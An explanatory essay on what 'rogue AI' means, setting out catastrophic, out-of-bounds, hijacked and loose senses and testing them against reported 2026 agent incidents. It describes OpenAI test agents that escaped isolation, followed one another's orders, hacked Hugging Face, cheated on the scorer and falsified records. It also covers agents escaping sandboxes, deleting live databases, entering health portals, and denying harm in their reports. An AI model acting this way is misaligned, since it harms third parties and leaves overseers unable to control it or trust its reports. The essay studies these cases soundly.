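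Bengio compares misaligned AI with corporations. Society wants useful goods and services from corporations, but the instruction they follow is closer to "maximise profit within the law", and some lobby to change the law. He thought that the language models of 2023 had "little or no agency", though AutoGPT had shown how to turn them into goal-driven systems. He wrote that a ban on giving autonomy to systems more powerful than GPT-4 would be a good start. Companies have since given such systems autonomy.

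### One of four classes of catastrophic risk

A month later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, sorted the risks into four classes by cause. In the first, malicious use, people do harm with AI on purpose. In the second, the AI race, competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems. The third, organisational risks, covers accidents in careless or overcomplicated institutions. The fourth is rogue AIs, where the cause lies inside the system itself. The paper describes these as "systems that pursue goals against our interests".

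They discuss four mechanisms. The best documented is proxy gaming, in which a system scores well on a measurable stand-in for the real goal and misses the goal itself. The others are easier to explain through people:

- In goal drift, a means becomes an end. People start out wanting money for what it buys, and some come to want it for its own sake. An agent might likewise begin to pursue something that was only useful to it at first. Hendrycks and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their account.
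- In power-seeking, an agent gathers resources or protects itself because that helps with almost any task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't fetch it if someone has switched it off.
- In deception, a system behaves well only while people are watching. Volkswagen's engine software did something similar on its makers' behalf, by lowering emissions only under laboratory test conditions.

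The classes overlap more than the classification suggests. In their chapter on malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues write that people could intentionally create rogue AIs, and give ChaosGPT as an example. A month after GPT-4's release, an open-source project turned the model into an agent and told it to "destroy humanity". It collected research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets, but could do little else. A more capable successor would count as malicious use because of the person who started it, and also as a rogue AI because of what it went on to do.

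The chapter on rogue AIs by Hendrycks and colleagues opens with much smaller cases, such as Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay, which began writing hateful tweets within 24 hours of its release in 2016 after users taught it to. Tay is fair evidence for their claim that AI is hard to control, but weak evidence about systems that pursue goals of their own, because it was mostly repeating what people had told it.

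Defence planners have also adopted the catastrophic meaning. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that a rogue AI could be a new class of threat actor. Defence planners are used to human opponents, whom they can usually deter with threats. A self-directed AI system might have such different motives that no threat would work on it.

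### Rogue actions in computer security

Security engineers use "rogue" for much smaller events. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) defines rogue actions as "unintended, harmful, or policy-violating agent behaviors". An attacker may cause one by hiding instructions in an email or on a web page, but one may also arise in ordinary work. An agent asked to "email Mike about the project update" might pick the wrong Mike and send him confidential information. Another might misread the buttons on a complicated website and buy something by accident.

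In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define rogue actions as tool calls that diverge from the user's intent. They show why no one can recognise these actions from the tool alone. A call to send money is appropriate if the user wrote "refund the person who sent me money last week", but is theft if the user wrote "summarize my inbox". In another of their examples, an agent got a "not found" message during a web search, looked up the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. If a user names the wrong file and the agent deletes it, however, the deletion falls within the request, so there is no reason for Sapien to block it.

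*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition about harm, defining a rogue agent as one whose actions depart from its authorised task "in ways that cause or risk harm". It also labels the first rogue step in each recorded run, so an agent might behave properly for seven steps and turn rogue at the eighth. Bengio instead applies "potentially rogue" to a system as a whole, based on what it could do.

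Security organisations disagree about whether a hijacked agent is rogue. OWASP (2025), a non-profit foundation for software security, lists "Agent Goal Hijack" first among the ten main risks of agentic applications and "Rogue Agents" separately, in last place. But in Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, the description of rogue agents begins with "compromised or malicious agents", which seems to include hijacked ones. Trend Micro, another security company, distinguishes three types of rogue AI. The subverted type is someone else's system that an attacker has taken over, the malicious type is an attacker's own AI, and the accidental type behaves contrary to its goals because of a design flaw or bug. Trend Micro's examples of the accidental type include HAL 9000 and a help chatbot that answers questions about careers with confidential salary data.

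Researchers have also coined terms that use the word "rogue", such as "rogue deployment" for a model running outside its developer's safety controls. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) describes another, the company's Taxonomy of Rogue AI Tactics and Routines. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind studied a million coding-agent tasks to develop a monitor for its Gemini Spark agent. The company says most incidents flagged so far came from agents that misunderstood instructions or pursued a goal too aggressively, not from deliberate action against Google.

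### Four senses of "rogue AI"

These uses fall into four senses. In the catastrophic sense, a rogue AI is an autonomous system that could harm a large part of humanity and people cannot stop. Bengio's definition doesn't require that people be unable to stop it, but his essay is about systems "from which we would lose control". In the out-of-bounds sense, a rogue AI acts outside the limits that its developers or operators set or intended, however much or little harm it does. In the hijacked sense, a rogue AI is one that an attacker has turned against its owner or user. In the loose sense, it is any AI system that produces shocking or faulty output.

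| Sense | Autonomy | Breach of limits | Attacker | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Required | Not required; the system may obey a murderous owner | Not required | A large part of humanity |
| Out-of-bounds | Enough to act without a person choosing that step | Required | Not required | Any, including none |
| Hijacked | Little; the system only has to follow the attacker's instructions | Required: it acts against its owner's or user's wishes | Required | Any |
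| Loose | Not required | Not required | Not required | Any; often only offence |

A system can be rogue in more than one sense at once. A hijacked agent that empties a bank account has usually also gone out of bounds, and Google's term "rogue actions" covers both. "Hijacked" is the better word when there was an attacker, because it shows that a person was behind the act. Trend Micro's malicious type fits the hijacked sense badly, because a criminal's own tool that attacks a bank is working as its owner intends, and the bank never owned it.

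None of the four senses requires consciousness or anything like a wish to rebel. Only the catastrophic sense requires large-scale harm, and people who know the term from films may think of that sense first.

### Misalignment, specification gaming and other neighbours

Misalignment is a problem with what a system pursues, and it doesn't always lead the system to act out of bounds. A badly misaligned model in a sealed sandbox with no tools may never cross a limit, because it can't reach one. An agent can also go out of bounds while trying to do exactly what its user wants, for example by sending a file to the wrong Mike.

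Specification gaming means meeting the letter of an objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues call much the same thing proxy gaming, and reward hacking is the version that involves a score. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi paid a reward for each rat tail, so people cut off the tails and let the rats go. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The system found a spot where it could hit the same three targets over and over, and it never finished the race. The boat often crashed and caught fire, but it scored more points than it would have by following the course.

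The boat did not go rogue in any useful sense. Nobody had forbidden it to go in circles, and it had no way of leaving the game. If every unintended result counted as a breach of intended limits, the out-of-bounds sense would cover nearly all bad performance. It is more useful to apply that sense only where someone set a limit on actions, or would obviously have set one if asked, such as "don't break into other people's computers". Felicia and colleagues call specification gaming a primary source of rogue behaviour. This fits the narrower use, because the shortest way to the highest score may cross such a limit.

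In malicious use, a person wants the harm. ChaosGPT did what its operator asked, so it stayed within the operator's limits, but someone had bypassed OpenAI's safety filters to get it running. Anyone who uses "rogue" to mean out of bounds therefore needs to say whose limits the system crossed. ChaosGPT broke the developer's rules on its user's orders, and calling it "rogue" adds little to that description.

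A malfunction is a failure to work. If a booking agent crashes halfway through a task and leaves the passenger without a confirmation, it has malfunctioned without doing anything it wasn't allowed to do. The distinction is less clear when a model makes something up. Trend Micro doesn't count common hallucinations as rogue, since they are always possible with this technology. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire for security staff, lists hallucination as a possible cause of rogue actions. Both positions are reasonable, because Google is concerned with actions taken through tools, as when an agent cancels a real booking because the model invented a new one.

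### What "loss of control" means

Loss of control usually means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can happen without any system going rogue. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a future in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems that behave as intended for years, and then find that they can't take those decisions back. An agent can also act outside its permitted limits with hardly any loss of control, if someone notices within a minute and switches it off.

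Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most people who write about losing control of AI never define control. The definitions of loss of control they found refer to failed human oversight, AI operating outside human control, or AI undermining control, and all assume that readers know what control is. They also cite the reply that nobody can lose control of AI because nobody ever had it.

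They propose asking whether people get what they want, as well as whether they can steer the machine. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably, or "set and get goals" for short. They point out that a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still be hungry.

On their account, control in this sense has four requirements. People must be able to choose goals and change them. They need a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with obstacles. And the parts of the system they rely on must work toward roughly the same ends.

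The two definitions can give opposite answers about whether people have lost control of an AI system. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to order medicines, and the staff have forgotten how to order them any other way. They can switch the system off whenever they like, so on the usual definition they are in control. But if it keeps ordering the wrong drugs, they can't get the medicines they need with or without it, so on Chin and colleagues' definition they have lost control. Or suppose a chess program is copying itself around some unused computers and nobody can delete it. On the usual definition people have lost control of the program, but on Chin and colleagues' definition they haven't, because it hardly affects anyone's goals.

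Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control to AI far less capable than a superintelligence, and that this has been possible for a long time. That is probably right, and it corrects the assumption that humans lose control only when a machine gains it. But their definition is so broad that a navigation app that sends a driver to the wrong town would cause a small loss of control. They accept this, and answer that control comes in levels and depends on who is supposed to have it. Anyone who reports a "loss of control" would then have to say who lost control, and over what, which would improve most reports. The usual definition is easier to compare with "rogue", because both terms are then about the same machine.

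### Three cases from before 2026, and a paperclip factory

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2003. A superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth, including the people on it, into paperclips and paperclip factories. Bengio's planet-sized computer has the same structure. The system is clearly rogue in the catastrophic sense. It does what its instructions say, so it is out of bounds only if intended limits count. They should count here, because anyone who asked for paperclips would have ruled out killing people if they had realised they needed to. The case is also specification gaming on an enormous scale, and it involves no attacker.

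In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the Morris worm, a real program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed itself even if the answer was yes, in case an administrator had faked that answer. This was far too often. By a widely repeated estimate, about 6,000 machines filled up with copies and slowed to a standstill.

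Morris's worm ran without human direction, spread further than he seems to have intended and was hard to stop, so it resembles an out-of-bounds rogue AI in every way except that it wasn't AI. It followed fixed rules and made no choices. Older terms fully describe the case. It was misuse, because Morris had no permission to enter those machines, and a design error, because he badly misjudged a number. A court convicted him in 1990 without needing to consider whether the worm had intentions. The case is a useful check on newer stories because it shows that a program with no intelligence can do things that look rogue, and do them very quickly.

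Prompt injection is a more recent problem. For example, an assistant asked to summarize a page of hotel reviews might follow hidden text on the page and forward the user's emails to a stranger. That assistant is rogue in the hijacked sense, and it is also out of bounds because the user asked only for a summary.

Sapien addresses this case by writing a policy from the user's request before the assistant reads any web page. The policy lists the sequences of tool calls that the task could need, and the harness refuses all others. The list would include reading reviews but not forwarding emails. Even when Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker had complete control of the agent, such policies ruled out 93 to 95 per cent of attacks on one benchmark and 62 to 85 per cent on another. A hijacker may still get what they want through actions that the task permits.

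Microsoft released its Bing chatbot to a small group of users in February 2023. The chatbot tried to persuade a *New York Times* reporter to leave his wife. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that when a philosophy professor disagreed with it, it replied, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Bing was rogue in the loose sense, since it could search the web and write replies but had no way to carry out blackmail and no tools for breaking into anyone's computer.

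### Can a chat model be rogue?

A chat model without tools cannot be rogue in the catastrophic sense as long as it only answers one message at a time, because it has almost no autonomy and stops when the user stops. Bengio warns that a rogue AI without a body could do great harm by manipulating people, but he means a system that pursues a goal, not a single conversation. If millions of conversations all pushed people in the same harmful direction, the harm could be large, though a person would still have to act on each push.

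The out-of-bounds sense is harder to rule out. Microsoft did not intend its chatbot to threaten professors, so Bing's replies were literally outside its limits. But if that were enough, every rude or forbidden answer would count as rogue AI, and the out-of-bounds sense would mean the same as the loose one. The security definitions avoid this by requiring an action. Tiffany and colleagues require a tool call, and Google's questionnaire requires an operation through a tool or another software interface. A chat model makes no tool calls, so under these definitions it can break rules about what to write without taking a rogue action.

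A chat model can be hijacked, however. Suppose someone pastes a contract into a chat window and asks whether it is safe to sign, but the other party has hidden a line in it telling any AI system to call the terms fair. If the model does so, an attacker has turned it against its user with text alone. Trend Micro likewise counts chat systems that attackers have manipulated as subverted rogue AI. The harm still depends on the user reading the answer and signing, but they asked the model because they couldn't judge the contract themselves.

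## Does "rogue" fit the incidents of 2026?

The incidents that put "rogue" into headlines in 2026 involved agents with tools, not chat models, and were only a few of the many agent incidents that year. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports 136 in the first ten months of the year, against 63 in all of 2025. It counts confirmed cases in which an action the agent chose did harm or gave an attacker what they wanted.

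To decide whether "rogue" fits a case, it helps to ask what task people set, which limits they stated and which they only assumed, what the system did, and which of the word's four senses that meets. Much depends on the limits. A stated limit is written into the instructions, such as "make no changes without asking". An assumed limit is not written down, usually because it seemed too obvious. For example, people rarely tell a house-sitter not to sell the furniture. A technical barrier, such as a blocked network connection, falls somewhere in between, because it suggests that its owner wanted to keep something in or out but doesn't spell out a rule.

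### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

From 7 July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test. Each agent had to break into a piece of practice software through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proves the break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of what they did instead. METR evaluates AI models, and two of its staff spent six days at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another research group. According to METR, the test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, so many agents had an impossible task.

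The only limit stated in the instructions was that each agent had to use only the specified weakness, and any other method would count as a failure. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents off the internet and separated from one another, and relied on technical barriers to do so. METR's summary of the instructions includes no rule about other companies' computers, so the limit against breaking into Hugging Face seems to have been assumed.

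The isolation failed, and agents that were stuck found one another on an unauthorised message board, where about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July and lists what the agents obtained, including credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. These were hundreds of separate runs, though a reader of the headlines might picture one machine. About 95 per cent of the agents used the same internal research model, and the rest used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

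Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. METR concluded instead that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. By the time of the attack, the agents had already worked out their flags by cheating, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they got the flags. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60 mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, and roughly 30 wanted solutions or other agents' records. An AI model sorted these motives, METR had no time to check the sorting closely, and the two motives often overlapped. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still names looking up solutions online as a primary driver.

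Either way, the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the flags they had, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag.

The agents often noted the limit in their written reasoning, although nobody had stated it. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". METR found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of the test. A few agents declined to join, including one that OpenAI quotes as calling the break-in "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined. In about 1,300 records, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did so.

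METR also looked for concealment and found that at least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions. About 7 per cent managed it in small experiments. Their stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer. They often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks but rarely about hiding from people.

All this clearly meets the out-of-bounds sense of "rogue". The agents ignored the stated rule about method, crossed barriers OpenAI had put up, and attacked a company that, by their own reasoning, was outside the task. Fortune's (2026) phrase "rogue AI incident" was accurate in that sense.

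The hijacked sense fits less well, because no outsider took the agents over, though they did take orders from one another. OpenAI describes an agent that held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because the user had not asked for it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. This resembles a hijacking, except that the order came from another agent in the same test, which had no hostile owner.

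It is harder to say whether OpenAI lost control. It could have stopped the agents at any time, but for a while its staff didn't know about the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs. On 27 June, for instance, staff followed up an alert and found an earlier message board that agents had used in the same kind of test, and they advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI's system for monitoring agents' reasoning was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

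Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. OpenAI could still switch the agents off, so it kept control under the usual definition of loss of control. It did lose some control under Chin and colleagues' definition, because people need to notice what is happening before they can intervene.

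Nobody has shown that the internal model was rogue in the catastrophic sense. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or anything that happened after 13 July. OpenAI could remove confidential details from METR's account, although METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. A bigger weakness is that METR had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR warns that Sol's summaries may be too charitable to the agents.

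### Public GitHub, three organisations and a health portal

In another case, an OpenAI model posted to public GitHub although its instructions ruled this out. The model was rogue in the out-of-bounds sense, even if the post did no damage. Because the limit was stated, nobody has to guess what the developers would have wanted, which can make a harmless post a clearer example of "rogue" than a deleted database.

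Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured. In such tests, the testers tell a model to attack practice targets and assume that it can reach nothing else. A locksmith who breaks into the wrong house because his employer sent him there hasn't gone rogue, unless he saw a stranger's name on the door and carried on. Similarly, the three organisations had not authorised the intrusions in either case, but "rogue" fits Anthropic's models only to the extent that they had signs that the targets were real.

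In November 2026 the AI search company Perplexity published results from a test in which it told agents built on twelve models to attack its own sandbox. Wang and colleagues note that several got past its network restrictions. Those agents did as they were told, so none of them was rogue, although "agent escapes sandbox" would correctly describe both this test and the one in July.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, or about 16 per 100 runs. The share of runs with such an action may be lower, since one run can contain several. "Unsanctioned" means only that nobody approved the action, so the total doesn't separate actions that broke an explicit instruction from those nobody had thought about.

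In September 2026, Australia began an inquiry into an OpenAI agent that had got into official health portals, including one for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the case offline with invented data and a browser that had a saved sign-in. Agents built on five current models used the sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 sessions of a control version. A saved sign-in makes entry possible, but it doesn't show that the browser's owner wanted an agent to go in. The rebuilt case can't establish what happened in Australia, but if the original agent did the same thing, it crossed a limit that people had probably assumed.

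### A stated limit that disappeared

Agents complicate the distinction between stated and assumed limits because they can lose a stated limit partway through a task. A user of the AI assistant OpenClaw told it only to suggest which emails to delete. During the task, the assistant shortened its history to save space and lost that instruction. It then deleted more than 200 emails.

This is the night-flight problem from the discussion of memory, but here it caused real losses. The assistant was out of bounds, but it wasn't defying the user's instruction, because that instruction was no longer in its prompt. Before calling such a system rogue in any stronger sense, an investigator needs to check what was in the prompt when the system acted, as well as what the user typed at the start.

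Stating a limit may also fail to change what agents do. Wang and colleagues used 70 agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 to test the first step of the Hugging Face incident, in which agents begin to communicate. Half of them could not finish their task because each needed a key that another agent held. When the settings listed a shared message board, 11 of these 35 agents posted requests for help there. When the settings listed a read-only source instead, none of the 70 agents posted.

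The researchers then ran a version with an explicit rule against messaging other agents, and 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted. That version also mentioned scoring, which the reports of the real incident don't, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that an explicit rule would have stopped the July agents from messaging each other.

### Rebuilding incidents with and without the blamed cause

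These tests belong to a larger project in which Wang and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, treated each news report as a claim they could test. Such reports usually describe what an agent did and suggest why, but they can't show whether the suggested cause was the real one.

They used AI agents to search the web and collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Another agent compared each one with the most detailed source available, such as a company's own investigation. It confirmed 168 as recorded and 76 after corrections. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. In one of those two, an AI agent had reportedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation blamed human error.

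The researchers kept an incident if an action the agent chose had caused the harm and they could reproduce it without training a model, which left 199. They sorted these into 38 classes by setting and cause, then used a fixed rule to pick the one or two incidents with the strongest evidence from each class. After adding some other incidents from the same classes, they had 108 replications of 96 incidents.

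Most replications have two versions, one with the reported cause of the incident, which the researchers call the hazard, and a control meant to differ only in lacking it. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing without permission. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work and the live site shared a database. In the replication with the hazard, an agent has to fix a fault in a program, and running the program's tests wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions.

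The size of the effect is the difference between two probabilities:

τ = P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without the hazard)

Over all replications, GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, did harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard (17.9 per cent) and in 1 of 549 control sessions (0.2 per cent), a difference of about 17.7 percentage points. The five current models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 per cent without it. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 separately on 63 of the replications. It repeated the mistake in 12 per cent of sessions, compared with 15 to 35 per cent for the other five models on the same replications.

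The study reproduced the reported harm in 89 per cent of the replications. This headline figure is less worrying than it sounds, because a replication counts as reproduced if the harm occurs in even one session.

| Stage | Replications reproduced | Running total out of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Five current models, main runs | 57 | 57 (53%) |
| Older or weaker models, same builds | 23 | 80 (74%) |
| Later rounds, after changes such as more turns or a missing product detail | 16 | 96 (89%) |

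Current models reproduced only about half of the cases at the first attempt, and 32 of the 108 passed the study's statistical test against their controls. The 23 cases that only older or weaker models reproduced involve mistakes that current models may no longer make. In one of them, an agent sent about $441,000 worth of cryptocurrency instead of a small sum.

### Harm without an attacker

Of the 199 incidents, 72 caused real-world harm, and 62 of those had no attacker. In those 62, the agent was carrying out its assigned task and missed an ordinary danger, such as a test that used the live database. Only 2 of the 72 involved prompt injection, although most of the attacks that researchers demonstrate on products use it.

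The word "rogue" fits 17 of the 72 incidents most naturally, a little under a quarter. In 10 of these the agent left its scope in pursuit of its goal, and in 7 it broke an explicit rule from its user. In 23 other incidents the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong folder or the wrong amount of money, and in 21 it took a serious step without the confirmation that a person would have needed.

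Agents left their scope in 27 of the 199 incidents, and 21 of those cases came from AI companies' own tests. This makes sense, because those tests combine hard tasks with weakened safeguards. The best-known "rogue" stories therefore come from a setting that most users will never encounter.

Wang and colleagues then asked why agents took the harmful step. They examined 164 harmful sessions from two models. In 64 of them, the agent had read something that showed the danger, but in all 164 it acted without first mentioning the danger in its own text. They then reran the cases that each model repeated most often, adding a note that stated the danger and its consequence. With this note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions. Across the five models, harm still occurred in 83 to 98 per cent of sessions with a note of the same length that didn't mention the danger, and in 67 to 80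 per cent when they repeated the user's rule. An agent set on causing damage would have no reason to stop when told that damage would follow, so this result suggests that the agents acted by mistake.

That explanation doesn't cover every case. In 22 of 49 harmful sessions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 15 of 49 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model took the same step again even with a warning directly before it. For these two models, the study found quite a lot of carelessness about a known danger, which is different from overlooking one.

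### What the findings imply for the word

The evidence supports using "rogue" for cases where an agent broke a stated limit that was still in its prompt, or an unstated limit that it had recognised in its own reasoning. Nearly all of these incidents are out of bounds in a literal sense, because no owner wants an agent to wipe a live database, so applying the word to all of them would add little information. The Hugging Face attack fits the narrower use, but the mistaken cryptocurrency transfer is better described as an accident.

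The word also affects what people try to fix. Someone who hears that an agent went rogue may ask for a more obedient model. In the study, restating the rule did little, and adding a check outside the model did more. The five models did no harm in the replications where a simulated user had to confirm risky actions. The researchers also recommend preventing agents from accessing the passwords to live systems.

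### What reported incidents cannot show

A collection of reported incidents can't show how often agents go wrong, because nobody counted the runs in which nothing happened. The 18 to 33 per cent applies to situations that researchers built around a known danger, and an ordinary user faces a much lower risk on an ordinary task. The rise from 63 incidents to 136 may reflect more agents or more reporters looking for such stories, as well as worse behaviour. People write about dramatic or embarrassing losses more than dull ones, and companies may never disclose what happens inside their systems. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

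The labels are uncertain too. AI models assigned them from summaries, and when another model relabelled the 72 real-world cases, its labels matched the originals in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker and in 55 on the cause. An agent's own account is also poor evidence of what happened. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message.

The rebuilt cases show that a hazard can produce the harm, but they can't prove that it did in the original incident, because the researchers didn't have the companies' logs. The method is also weakest on the cases closest to the popular idea of a rogue AI. Three of the 12 replications that never reproduced the harm came from companies' tests of models, where the agent had to take a step that nothing in its task called for, such as reaching a machine outside the test. These failures don't clear the original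 agents, because the reports may have left out whatever led them to take that step.

A record of past incidents also can't rule out a future catastrophe. The table leaves out the loose sense of "rogue" because every case fits it.

| Case | Limit | Catastrophic sense | Out-of-bounds sense | Hijacked sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Method stated; isolation enforced by barriers; other companies apparently assumed | Not shown | Yes, and the agents' reasoning recognised it | No outside attacker, though agents followed one another's orders |
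| OpenAI model on public GitHub | Stated | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | Assumed by the testers | No | Depends on what showed that the targets were real | No |
| UK AI Security Institute, 19 actions in 122 runs | The total doesn't separate stated from assumed | No | Only for actions that crossed a set or obvious limit | No known attacker |
| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | Probably assumed | No | Probably | No known attacker |
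| OpenClaw assistant and 200 emails | Stated, then lost from the prompt | No | Yes, but without an instruction left to defy | No |
| Cryptocurrency transfer of about $441,000 | Assumed | No | Only literally; "accident" is better | No |

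## Arguments for and against saying that an AI "went rogue"

Critics and defenders of the phrase "went rogue" mostly agree about what happened in the Hugging Face attack. They disagree about what readers will take the phrase to mean, and about who gains from that. This section starts with the defence because many critics reject a claim that defenders don't make.

### Limits crossed while nobody noticed

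Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that the July system was "definitely rogue" in one sense. OpenAI had intended it to solve a task, and it did something clearly unintended. Hobbhahn did not mean that the model had developed malicious goals. Others add a point about supervision, and the full argument goes like this:

1. A system has gone rogue if it acts outside limits that its developers set or plainly intended, without a person choosing those actions.
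2. The July agents got out of a test environment and broke into another company. Nobody at OpenAI chose this.
3. OpenAI did not notice until the attack was over.
4. So the agents went rogue, and for a time their developer was in no position to stop them.

Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) stresses that nobody told the system to attack, and compares it to a genie that grants a wish literally. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, was more concerned about the supervision. When OpenAI announced that it now checked an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each step separately, he was surprised that it hadn't done so before. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agents had already spent weeks exploiting OpenAI's own testing systems. The blogger Zvi, in *More On An Internal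 OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, blamed both the model's misalignment and the company's "colossal failure of supervision and procedure".

The point about supervision is serious, but it concerns the overseers rather than the system. It also doesn't distinguish rogue systems from other harmful ones. Perez analysed 1,213 incidents of harm from many kinds of AI, sorted by two language models, and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of them. The argument therefore depends mostly on the system having crossed limits.

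The best reply is that "rogue" is too strong a word for what happened in July. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites the writer Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that merely misbehaves, as in July, and a true rogue AI, which has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. The post also asks whether the agents would have tricked Hugging Face's staff if that had been easier than hacking, and whether they would have resisted someone who tried to turn them off. If reporters use "rogue" for July, they will need another word for a system that does those things.

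That is a good reason to specify which sense of "rogue" is meant, but it doesn't make Hobbhahn's use wrong. Hammond's distinction is also hard to apply here, because some of the agents showed interest in falsifying their records, though mainly to fool the automatic scorer.

### Responsibility

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, wrote on social media that phrases like "going rogue" make the challenge of control "much harder than it already is". Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, takes this further and calls such language convenient for technology companies, because human responsibility fades if the public believes that the agents act on their own. In numbered form:

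1. Someone who goes rogue leaves another's control by their own doing.
2. People who hear this blame the supervisor less.
3. The makers of an AI system set its task, its permissions and its monitoring.
4. The system itself can't pay damages, lose a licence or go to prison.
5. So "went rogue" moves blame from people who could have acted differently to something that can't bear it.

Ahmed connects this with "accountability laundering", a phrase used by Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California. In Barcelona, months before the July attack, Crawford described a "shell game" in which the designer, the company that deploys a system, its business customer and the end user can each blame one of the others. Her list contains only people and companies. Saying that an AI "went rogue" adds the machine to that list, and it is the easiest to blame because it cannot defend itself.

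Higgins (2026) makes the charge more bluntly in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, writing that the label lets companies like OpenAI escape blame. He argues that the agents that entered government databases were unrestricted, so they had nothing to break away from, and that OpenAI could simply have told them not to hack. His main evidence is a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a review of the agents' internet access. Altman didn't mention in the post what instructions the agents had. Higgins's claim that the company could have set tighter controls is stronger, though tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that a rule in the prompt might not have been enough.

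The 1983 film *WarGames* is often used to illustrate the responsibility of an AI's makers. In the film, a teenage hacker starts what he thinks is a game but is actually a simulation of a third world war on a military computer. The military has put the same computer in charge of real missiles because people might hesitate to launch them. The computer carries on with the game, locks officials out and searches for the launch codes. *The 'War Games' problem*, by Desai, a law scholar at the Georgia Institute of Technology, uses the film to argue that computer scientists have long understood the danger of giving an AI agent a goal without controlling what it can do. The officials who connected a game-playing program to missiles are at fault in the film, since the computer has no hostile intent.

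Garrett Gross, a security specialist, told IT Brew that people should write the rules in advance and have machines enforce them. Such a rule would have kept the computer in *WarGames* from changing passwords or looking for launch codes. He doubts that a person who clicks "approve" at the end could keep up with a fast attack. Having to decide on a system's limits before it runs would make the responsibility of the people who set it up even clearer.

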